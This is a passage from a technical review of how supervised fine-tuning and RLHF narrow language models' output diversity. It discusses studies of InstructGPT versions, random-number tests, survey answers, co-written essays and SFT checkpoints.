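Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. With LLaMA, this method's summaries of different posts were about as diverse in wording and meaning as those from plain SFT, or more so. Because best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF, they argue that the reward model alone cannot explain why RLHF reduced diversity across posts.

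This inference is reasonable but limited, because best-of-16 stays much closer to the SFT model than RLHF typically does. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to summaries containing some stock phrase, that might have no visible effect when it picks from sixteen ordinary summaries, but a large effect when PPO can make the phrase thousands of times more likely.

The OPT results are also less clear-cut. The researchers used best-of-64 for these models, and its embedding distance across inputs was 0.71 or 0.72 at every size, slightly below SFT. At 6.7B, it was below RLHF too. For that model, selection by the reward model slightly reduced variety across posts and RLHF did not reduce it, the reverse of the LLaMA pattern.

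The comparison also concerns diversity across posts, which fell only slightly. Per-input diversity fell a lot, but the main chart of it omits best-of-16.

### What did the model gain?

RLHF produced better summaries than SFT, and best-of-16 produced the best, according to GPT-4, which compared each summary with a reference summary. The order was the same on CNN/DailyMail news articles, which the models had not trained on. All three did worse on news than on Reddit by similar amounts, so RLHF kept its lead over SFT but did not adapt better to unfamiliar text on this task. The reward model lost little accuracy on news, agreeing with human choices 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit.

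GPT-4 is a fair stand-in for OpenAI's labellers, since its choices on Reddit summaries matched theirs 71.7% of the time, about as often as the labellers matched each other. In a small human check, two raters judged 25 summaries from each model on each dataset. On Reddit, they preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 48% of the time, and the SFT summary to the reference 40% of the time. On news, both figures were 30%. Each percentage is based on only 50 judgements, so the check neither confirms nor refutes the gains measured with GPT-4.

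RLHF had a clearer advantage in following instructions. On requests with several linked steps, which differed most from the training prompts, the RLHF model's quality held up much better than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues conclude that current methods trade diversity for generalisation, meaning good performance on new kinds of input. They suspect some of this trade-off is unavoidable and some comes from flaws in the methods.

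### Why did a stronger KL penalty lower diversity?

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA policies with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that higher values made summaries less diverse and generally worse. If RLHF narrowed outputs by pulling the policy away from the SFT model, a stronger penalty should have preserved more variety.

The formula for the optimal policy predicts the opposite. If two summaries are equally likely under the SFT model and labellers prefer one of them 60 to 40, the optimal policy favours that one by more than 10^17 to one at β = 0.01, but only by 60 to 40 at β = 1. If the scores of the SFT model's summaries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 is only 0.5 nats from the SFT model, so its summaries should be nearly as varied. PPO starts from the SFT model, so at β = 1 the policy begins very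 close to the optimum and only has to stay there.

The trained policies must have ended up away from the optimum, and the study does not establish why. One hypothesis is that training magnified noise. The researchers normalised the advantages, rescaling each batch so that its advantages always had the same spread. Near the optimum, summaries differ little in reward after the penalty, so much of the variation in advantages comes from errors in the value function's estimates. Rescaling turns these errors into full-sized updates, which could make the policy drift by chance towards a few kinds of summary.

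Another possibility is that the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was poorly matched to the stronger penalty. The researchers chose the rate by comparing rewards in ordinary training. If they kept it when they made the penalty twenty times as strong, the penalty's corrections may have overshot and made training unstable, which would fit the drop in quality.

A single unlucky run is a less likely explanation, because the researchers saw little difference between RLHF runs with different random seeds. The KL divergence reached at each β would help to decide between the other explanations, but the charts of the sweep show only quality and diversity. If the divergence at β = 1 were close to zero, the summaries would be about as varied as the SFT model's, so a real loss of variety implies that the policy moved away from the SFT model despite the penalty.

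A larger β did keep Stiennon and colleagues' policies closer to the SFT model, so the sweep is only weak evidence that strong penalties reduce diversity in general. It is better evidence that PPO can narrow a model's outputs for reasons unrelated to its objective. If PPO had this effect at β = 1, it may also explain part of the loss of diversity at β = 0.05, the setting used for the main results.

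### Instruction following

The researchers also ran initial diversity tests on instruction-following models and found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They did not find this reassuring, because the tests could easily have missed a real loss of diversity. Their measures suit short outputs such as a single sentence, but answers to instructions are usually much longer. RLHF also tended to lengthen the answers, and most of the measures change with length.

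A later study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), supports their caution. It used the same base model and instruction-following test sets, with 16 responses per prompt. SFT and the preference-trained models scored about equally on an average of three diversity measures. On embedding distance alone, PPO and most of the other methods scored below SFT. The exception was ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in a single step. The comparison is imperfect because the preference-trained models also learned from safety examples and the SFT model did not. If they learned a standard way to decline harmful requests, similar refusals could have spread to other answers.

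### Summarising news after training on Reddit

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide more recent evidence on summaries in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a newer open model, on the same Reddit comparisons, but measured diversity on CNN/DailyMail articles. As in the earlier study, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs.

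For SFT, some models were trained on Reddit summaries, some on news summaries and some on both. A fourth group was trained on news summaries written by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This group's preference data were also synthetic, and always labelled the larger model's summary as better than the original. The table gives EAD first and embedding distance second, both per input.

| Source of SFT examples | SFT only | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
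|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.21 | 0.68 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.24 |
| Reddit and news | 0.87 / 0.31 | 0.76 / 0.25 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.72 / 0.21 |
| News | 0.77 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.31 | 0.77 / 0.30 |
| News, written by a larger model | 0.51 / 0.07 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.07 |

The Reddit row is closest to OpenAI's pipeline, and it matches the LLaMA results well. PPO cut embedding distance by more than half and EAD by about a quarter, while the entailment measure hardly changed (1.08 to 1.07). The same pattern appeared with a different base model, research team and kind of text.

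However, this PPO run also behaved oddly in other ways. An automated judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred the SFT model's summaries to the reference summaries 60% of the time on Reddit posts, the kind of text the model had trained on. After PPO, that rate fell to 44%, although it rose from 36% to 60% on news. OpenAI's RLHF models, by contrast, clearly improved on Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the decline on Reddit partly to PPO's well-known instability.

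Like PPO, GRPO optimises the policy against a reward model with a KL penalty. It did about as well as PPO on news (59%) and much better on Reddit (63%), while losing less than half as much embedding distance. Better summaries therefore did not require most of the loss of variety seen with PPO. The amount lost depended heavily on the choice of algorithm, or on how well it happened to run.

In the Reddit row, where models were trained on human comparisons, PPO has the lowest diversity scores of all. The statement by Karouzos and colleagues that "online RL preserves diversity" therefore does not hold for this kind of training. They base it on the bottom row, where PPO and GRPO kept far more variety than DPO. Both are online RL methods, meaning that they train on the policy's own fresh samples.

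In the news row, preference training barely reduced diversity. The only drop was in EAD under GRPO, from 0.77 to 0.75. However, SFT on news had already reduced embedding distance to 0.30, compared with 0.46 after SFT on Reddit. DPO also barely improved quality, raising the win rate on news from 55% to 57%, so it may have preserved diversity mainly by changing very little.

The bottom row shows the lowest embedding distance in the study, which SFT produced without a reward model. After training on the larger model's summaries, Llama-3.1-8B described each article in nearly the same way every time, though its wording still varied somewhat. Many of its summaries also followed a template, beginning with "The article discusses" and then saying what "the author argues". With preference training on the same synthetic data, about 10% of summaries used this template, compared with 0.2% for models trained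 on Reddit data. The larger model's rate was 10.5%, so the smaller model reproduced the template almost exactly as often. The judge preferred the SFT model's summaries to the reference summaries 83% of the time, the best result on news for this model. It compared summaries one article at a time, so its preferences could not take into account how alike they were.

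## What have tests of InstructGPT and its successors shown?

Outside researchers who tested the InstructGPT models OpenAI sold for narrowing did not know at first that these models differed from the ones in OpenAI's paper. They found clear repetition in some settings, but it is harder to say how much came from RLHF because OpenAI changed several things between versions.

### Random numbers and stock answers

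*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is a collection of observations by a researcher who writes as janus, published by the AI safety company Conjecture. It compares text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, with davinci, the base version of GPT-3. OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, so janus could inspect part of the output distribution directly.

One prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and stopped just before the answer. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Small changes in wording usually did not change the most likely number, but an entirely different prompt often did. The most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%, whereas an even spread would give each number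 about 1%.

That range runs from a mild bias to near collapse. If the favourite has 10% and the other 100 numbers share the rest evenly, there are about 87 effective numbers. If it has 70%, there are about 7. Both figures are upper limits, since the other numbers are unlikely to be equally common.

People have favourite numbers too, so a model that imitates a person picking a number may be right to favour some. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still strongly favoured the highest number. When the prompt imitated a Python session, however, text-davinci-002's numbers were more even than davinci's, so it could still produce a fairly flat distribution, but only in some formats.

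When asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered that there is no one answer to this question, often with a probability above 99% for each token. If each token had a probability of exactly 99%, the same 50-token answer would appear about 60% of the time. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. Several of the InstructGPT samples that Ouyang and colleagues printed also open with "There is no", although those came from the RLHF-trained models in their paper.

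To test how stable this answer was, janus changed words partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. After one insertion, about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the answer still ended with the same sentence. janus needed several attempts to find a change that led to a different conclusion. janus calls such end points attractors and reports finding none in the base model, even at low temperatures.

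Raising the temperature did not help much. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. Suppose the expected token has a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative has 0.99%, and 30,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. A higher temperature makes the sensible alternative more likely, but it also makes each of the nonsensical tokens more likely, and there are far more of them.

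| Temperature | Expected token | Sensible alternative | All nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 94% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.9 | 47% | 4% | 49% |

The nonsensical tokens are individually very rare, but there are so many of them that they take over before the sensible alternative becomes common.

janus came to doubt that a memorised, cautious reply to controversial questions explained the narrowing. When janus asked for a "greentext", a short first-person story in the style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot, the lawyer soon left in sample after sample. The training data are unlikely to have contained many such stories, so the narrowing seemed to have spread to unfamiliar prompts. Some prompts still gave varied continuations, and questions and instructions were the most likely to give repetitive ones.

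### How OpenAI trained the versions it sold

The post's title originally included "due to RLHF". janus then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction at the top. The observations still stand, but they are not evidence about RLHF.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, made it easy to assume, mistakenly, that the models on sale were trained with the published RLHF recipe. It describes that recipe and calls the resulting models the new default for customers. It mentions only in a footnote that the versions on sale used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method".

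OpenAI later named this method FeedME in an index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces in part. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) identifies the model each version came from.

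| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None (base GPT-3) | None |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | More text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | An improved version of text-davinci-002 | PPO against reward models |

Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 therefore mixes the effect of FeedME with the effect of a different base model. The difference in base model probably matters little for random numbers, since janus notes that code-davinci-002's predictions were typically very similar to davinci's. This suggests that the bias towards 97 comes from FeedME, which is a form of SFT.

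It is less clear why FeedME would have this effect. Selecting highly rated samples and imitating them should narrow a model only mildly. With unlimited samples, the new model would ideally produce each response in proportion to its probability under the model that wrote the samples, multiplied by its chance of a top rating. If two responses are equally common and one gets a 7 in 60% of cases and the other in 40%, the new model produces them in a 60/40 ratio. Under the RLHF formula with β at 0.05, a 60/40 preference becomes 99.97/0.03.

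However, the samples may already have been narrow. In the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader reports that Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, said they came from a mix of earlier trained models, with "very few samples from base models if any". If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their tendencies by imitation. It could also have become overconfident because it was trained for many epochs on a small set of examples, or because the demonstrators all wrote the same sort of cautious reply. OpenAI has not released the data needed to distinguish these explanations.

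### Did the RLHF version collapse too?

When OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO, other researchers at Conjecture repeated some of the tests. Their post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compares text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 and the base models by measuring the entropy of the next-token distribution when the prompt calls for a number.

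On the original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97 as text-davinci-002 had. The researchers compared entropies on four prompts, two from janus and two new ones imitating a Python session and a command line. They found that the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the others. On another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy. They consider that result weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 mostly did not continue that prompt with a number in the range.

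They also gave the greentext about the chatbot's lawyer to davinci, at temperature 0.3. Of ten completions, six had somebody leave, three fell into endless repetition, and one did neither. This suggests that leaving is a natural way for that story to go, and not necessarily a habit that fine-tuning introduced. But a temperature of 0.3 exaggerates whatever is already likely. A token twice as probable as another at temperature 1 becomes about ten times as probable at 0.3. Six departures in ten are therefore compatible with a much more varied distribution at temperature 1.

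The larger weakness is that random numbers test only one token. The entropies are also uncertain, because OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and the researchers had to show the highest value each entropy could take. Even exact entropies for one token would be little evidence of how varied longer answers are. janus retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that the company had accidentally over-optimised to produce positive text. Whatever story it started from, it ended up describing a wedding party. One commenter on the reply pointed out that such a model could have many likely words to choose from at each step and still always arrive at a wedding.

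The same commenter had found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 at poetry. When the commenter spent an evening trying to get Japanese waka verse, text-davinci-002 readily changed topics and forms, while text-davinci-003 produced nothing usable. This is one person's impression, but it concerns the kind of variety that users tend to miss when it is gone. The researchers had tried to use embeddings to measure differences between whole completions, but gave up because similar completions came out far apart.

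They also offer a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the base model, which limits how far its entropy can fall, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They concede that the limit may be too loose to matter, and the published InstructGPT settings suggest that it is. Moving from an even spread over 101 numbers to a single number gives a KL divergence of log 101, or 4.6 nats. With β at 0.02, the penalty is 0.09 points of reward, which the policy recovers if labellers prefer that number by just 52 to 48. The published recipe also keeps the policy near the SFT model rather than the base model, so if SFT had already caused collapse, the penalty would help to preserve it.

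Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is better than comparing it with davinci, because both models descend from code-davinci-002. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI may have used newer data for the later model and its index does not specify what SFT came before PPO. The random-number results show that training with PPO need not produce this particular collapse, but not that PPO leaves variety unaffected. The researchers describe their conclusion as "confident but not certain". They later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report had shown an RLHF model giving overconfident, lower-entropy answers to test questions.

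### Survey answers

A much larger test of text-davinci-003 found that its answers were severely concentrated. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

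On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, such as approval of Joe Biden. People's answers vary far more, even within a single political party. Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they reordered the options or reworded the prompt template, so a bias towards option A does not explain them.

They then tested whether the model had settled on the most popular answer in some group. They sharpened each political group's distribution of answers, giving more weight to the most common ones, as a low temperature does to a model's outputs. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates well. In effect, it gave the typical liberal answer nearly every time, even though real liberals disagree with one another.

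This closely resembles the RLHF formula's prediction that a small majority can turn into near-certainty. But that prediction concerns the preferences of OpenAI's labellers, and nobody knows how they would have answered Pew's questions or whether they ever compared responses to similar questions.

To compare models with the public, Santurkar and colleagues used this score, averaged over questions:

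alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of options, which are numbered in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability by one option counts as 1. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over four options. A model that always gives the most popular answer would have to move 30% of its probability by one place, 20% by two and 10% by three to match them, so W is 1.0 and the score is 0.67. A model that spreads its probability evenly whatever the question has a W of 0.5 and scores 0.83. A model can therefore score high without reflecting any information about people's opinions, and ada, a very small base model, scored higher than all the others on every political and income group the paper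 tabulates in its main text. A low score can mean that a model concentrates its probability too much, favours the wrong answers, or both.

With that caution, the scores of OpenAI's larger models help show how the methods differ. The table shows how closely each model matches three of the political groups.

| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
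| text-davinci-001 (FeedME) | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-003 (PPO) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-001 is the cleanest, because FeedME is the only known difference between the two models. The drop in score is nearly as large as the gap between davinci and text-davinci-003. Supervised training on demonstrations and highly rated samples, without PPO, was therefore enough to move a model well away from the public's distribution of answers. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. AI21's fine-tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, scored 0.804 with moderates, almost the same as its base model, j1-grande, which scored 0.810.

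On the other hand, Santurkar and colleagues call text-davinci-003's extreme convergence on modal views "quite unique" among the nine models. It scored below text-davinci-002 with all three groups. The PPO version therefore looks narrower than the FeedME version on opinions, the reverse of what the Conjecture researchers found with random numbers. Both results could easily be right, because nothing in a request for a random number makes 97 a better answer than 58, whereas a reward model may well learn that some opinions please labellers more than others. As before, PPO is only one of the things that may have changed between the two versions.

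The format also limits what one can conclude, because the survey questions require a choice of one letter, and text-davinci-003 rarely refused. In an ordinary conversation, a model that gives 99% to "approve" might write a paragraph that sets out several views. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to free text. When told to answer as a member of a particular group, most of the models came somewhat closer to that group's answers, but they still matched some groups better than others.

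### Essays by people using the models

A model with narrow outputs might not narrow what people write with it, since they can reject its suggestions. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested this with 38 experienced writers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. They wrote 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics: one alone, one with davinci and one with text-davinci-003. The researchers randomised the order and the topics.

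Writers could press the tab key to see five suggested continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but did not have to use any. Padmakumar and He set the temperature at 0.9 and added a penalty for repeating words, so that their sampling settings would not themselves produce uniform text.

The writers used the two models about equally, so any difference in variety is unlikely to come from heavier use of one model. They asked for suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepted one about 70% of the time with either model. The model wrote 36% of the characters in the davinci essays and 32% in the text-davinci-003 essays.

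To compare what the essays argued, the researchers had another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, reduce each one to a list of key points. They used ROUGE to measure each essay's average word overlap with the others on the same topic. They also grouped similar key points and counted the distinct ones that remained. The table gives this count at one of the four similarity thresholds they tried.

| | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
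|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that are distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Share of five-word phrases that are distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with text-davinci-003 were more alike, in both overlap and key points, than essays written with davinci or by people alone. Essays written with davinci did not differ significantly in overlap from those people wrote alone. With text-davinci-003, overlap was only about 8% higher than when people wrote alone, a difference that a reader of two or three essays would hardly notice. Repeated phrases more than doubled, but only from 0.9% to 2.3%. Many of the most common phrases echoed the question. For example, "keep up with the news" appeared 14 times with text-davinci-003 and 6 times in the essays people wrote alone.

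The statistical tests probably make the overlap result look somewhat stronger than it is. Padmakumar and He used a test that treats the essays' scores as independent, but every comparison between two essays counts towards both their scores, and each writer contributed several essays. However, the result does not depend on that test alone. The number of distinct key points was lowest with text-davinci-003 at all four thresholds, and those differences were significant in a separate permutation test.

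The software had recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could tell which text came from the writer and which from the model. They matched each key point to the most similar sentence in its essay, and credited the point to the model if the model had written more than half of that sentence. People's own points were about equally alike whichever model they used, but the points from text-davinci-003 were more alike than those from davinci. The repeated phrases also came mainly from the model's text, while the writers' own phrasing stayed as varied as when they worked alone. So the writers included more uniform text from the model, but their own thinking and writing did not become more uniform, at least within a single session.

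The five continuations that text-davinci-003 suggested at any one moment also overlapped more with one another than davinci's did, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11. This is a loss of per-input diversity, since all five continue the same text. The similarity between finished essays is closer to a loss of across-input diversity, because each writer gave the model a different draft to continue, though on a shared topic.

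Some of davinci's extra variety may have been irrelevant or badly written. Writers accepted suggestions from davinci and text-davinci-003 equally often, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because a writer needed just one good suggestion out of five. The rates could be equal even if davinci offered two usable continuations and three strange ones, while text-davinci-003 offered five usable ones that all made the same argument.

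Random assignment makes this good evidence that the choice of model affected the essays. Padmakumar and He attribute the effect to fine-tuning on human feedback, but their design cannot establish this, because text-davinci-003 differs from davinci in its base model and supervised training as well as its use of PPO. A third group of writers using text-davinci-002 would have helped to separate the effect of PPO from that of supervised fine-tuning, and a fourth using code-davinci-002 would have shown the effect of the newer base model.

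### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

Later research has studied models from many companies rather than just one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses Infinity-Chat, a dataset of open-ended requests from real users. It reports that individual models give similar answers each time they receive the same request, and that models from different developers independently arrive at much the same answers. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor involving time, the responses of many models reportedly fell into just two clusters.

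Similarity between models needs a different explanation from repetition within one. Even if RLHF narrowed each model's output to a single metaphor, that metaphor could differ from model to model. If they all use the same one, their training must have had some influence in common, which may be similar web text, raters with similar tastes, or one another's outputs.

*Artificial Hivemind* also compares human ratings of responses with scores from reward models and other automated judges. The scores matched the ratings less closely when responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. This is unsurprising when one score represents many raters, but it does not show that any policy narrowed as a result.

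Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute several of these findings. They re-examined the metaphors about time using plots, clustering methods and labels for what each response compares time to. None of these supported describing the responses as two clusters.

Their second objection is to the baseline. The original study judged how similar responses to one request were by comparing them with responses to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if two different people wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the reported similarity would appear among any answers to the same prompt. Some of the effect remains after their analysis, and they do not claim to settle whether the "hivemind" is real.

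A better baseline would be answers to the same request from many different people, or from the base models before any fine-tuning. Only the base models' answers would show whether fine-tuning had reduced variety. Even with those answers, researchers could not tell from a survey of finished models which training step was responsible, because companies combine their own web data, demonstrations and preference training, and seldom publish enough detail for comparison. Separating the effects of those steps requires checkpoints from before and after each one, which some developers of open models have released.

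## Which training stage narrows the distribution?

Checkpoints from open models show that SFT can remove more than half of a base model's variety before preference training begins, and that preference training often removes more. The studies reach different conclusions about which stage matters most, largely because they used different SFT examples and points of comparison.

### How SFT can narrow outputs

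SFT minimises this loss over a set of example responses:

loss(π) = −E[log π(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the example response to it, and E is the average over the examples. If p is the distribution of responses that the example writers would give to a prompt, the expected loss equals H(p) + KL(p ‖ π). The writers' entropy, H(p), does not depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches theirs. If 60% of writers would recommend tea and 40% coffee, the ideal SFT model recommends them in the same proportions. If labellers preferred tea by the same margin, the RLHF optimum at a small β would recommend it almost every time.

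Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows a base model's outputs if the training examples are less varied than the base model's own text, which they usually are. Given a question, a base model may answer it, add more questions or imitate a forum thread. Training on examples of good answers teaches it only to answer the question.

SFT can also leave a model's outputs narrower than its examples, especially when there is only one example per prompt. Suppose a dataset has many similar prompts about drinks, and 60% of the example answers recommend tea. A model that learns the general pattern gives tea a probability of 60% each time, for a loss of 0.67. A model that memorises every answer has a training loss near zero. But on a new prompt, it may give 99% to whichever drink went with the most similar training prompt. If that guess is no better than chance, its loss on new prompts is about 2.2.

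Something like this could have happened to InstructGPT's SFT baseline, whose validation loss rose after the first of its 16 epochs. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare how varied the responses were after one, two and 16 epochs, so this is untested. It would mainly affect the baseline, because PPO started from models trained for two epochs.

The best evidence that longer SFT narrows outputs comes from reasoning tasks. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, measured pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. During SFT, pass@1 rose while pass@k fell quickly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is above 99%. If it then always solves one and never the other, both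 figures become 50%.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model's answers and reasoning steps become less varied across SFT checkpoints, and suggests overfitting as the likely reason. Both studies support the idea that long SFT makes a model overconfident, but because they use problems with one correct answer, they don't show how large the effect would be for stories or summaries.

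### SFT can move variety in either direction

If the loss rewards matching the examples, SFT on sufficiently varied examples should make a narrow model more varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested this using collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

Another measure of the effective number of responses is 1/C. The collision ratio, R, is the model's C divided by the C of the people it should imitate. At R = 2, the model has half as many effective responses as those people do.

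Skobelev and colleagues show that, for a single next token, the average of R over repeated training runs is:

E[R] = 1 + [variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)] / C(p)

The sum runs over all tokens a, and b(a) is the average error in the model's probability for a. The variance is how much the fitted probabilities differ between runs, added up over tokens. This variance makes models too narrow even if they are right on average. Suppose the true split is 50/50, but half the runs learn 70/30 and the other half learn 30/70. The bias is zero, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50, so R is 1.16.

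The last term can be negative, which makes the model too varied. This happens, for instance, when a model starts with its probability spread over thousands of tokens and has seen too little data to concentrate it on the right ones.

They also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most √KL(p ‖ π), so a model that fits its target closely cannot be much narrower or broader than the target. For a one-letter survey answer, a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. The limit is of little use for long responses, because divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token response reaches a divergence of 1, which gives a limit of 1, and no two probabilities can differ by more than that anyway.

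Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on answers to three social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before this training, three models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but training on small amounts of data made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

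A second experiment used programs people wrote to solve coding problems. Exact matches between programs are rare, so the researchers measured how similar their structures were. The four models started with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64; some were too varied and some too narrow. Training on the human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1.

This is strong evidence that SFT can widen outputs as well as narrow them, but the conditions favoured widening. Both datasets contained many people's responses to the same questions or problems, and the models in the survey results were stopped early to avoid overfitting. By contrast, InstructGPT's SFT baseline had one demonstration per prompt, and its training continued as validation loss rose.

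### SFT on examples from another model

Many developers now use responses from existing models as SFT examples, and this can carry narrow outputs from one model to the next. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained several models on Alpaca, a set of instructions whose answers came from text-davinci-003. They then compared repeated responses using Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap in words and phrases. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less variety. Three of their models had no fine-tuning beforehand:

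| Model | Story continuations, before → after SFT | Short instructions, before → after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 → 22.5 | 12.7 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 → 24.5 | 13.9 → 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 → 23.8 | 8.4 → 35.9 |

Overlap on stories roughly doubled for Mistral and OLMo and rose about 2.6-fold for Pythia. On instructions, it more than tripled for all three. An automated judge rated the responses better after SFT in every case, so some of the lost variety was probably incoherent or irrelevant text. The narrowing occurred without any reward model or preference data in the experiment itself, but RLHF was involved indirectly, since OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO.

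Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that SFT narrows outputs because it neglects rare patterns in the examples and makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining. Their evidence comes from changing the loss while keeping the same data. One version of the loss gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and discourages overconfidence. It cut Mistral-12B's overlap on instructions from 44.5 to 21.2, while quality fell slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 out of 5.

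The choice of loss clearly matters, but this does not establish the two causes. They prove that one component of the new loss in effect fits a sharpened copy of the model's distribution to the examples. Sampling from the unsharpened model then gives flatter probabilities, much like raising the temperature. They argue that the effect is not identical in practice because SFT stops before reaching the optimum.

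Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse source models can reduce the narrowing. If SFT leaves a narrow model, the narrowing can carry over into RLHF, where that model becomes the reference for the KL penalty. For this reason, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue for preventing collapse during SFT instead of trying to repair it later.

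### Measuring one stage at a time

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues took a series of models, mainly smaller members of the Pythia family of open base models, through a typical training pipeline. At each step, they measured the change in the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions and in how much its finished outputs differed from one another. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected these two measures differently.

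A model can have low next-token entropy and still produce varied responses. Suppose it chooses evenly among ten opening words, each of which leads to a fixed 100-token answer quite different from the others. Its entropy averages only 0.023 nats per token, even though it can give ten distinct answers. A model that rewords one answer in many ways has higher entropy per token but less variety in content. Studies that measure only next-token entropy could therefore attribute the narrowing to a different training stage than studies that compare whole responses.

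*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) tested two generations of OLMo, a family of open models. The Allen Institute for AI develops OLMo and releases a checkpoint after each training stage. The stages were SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

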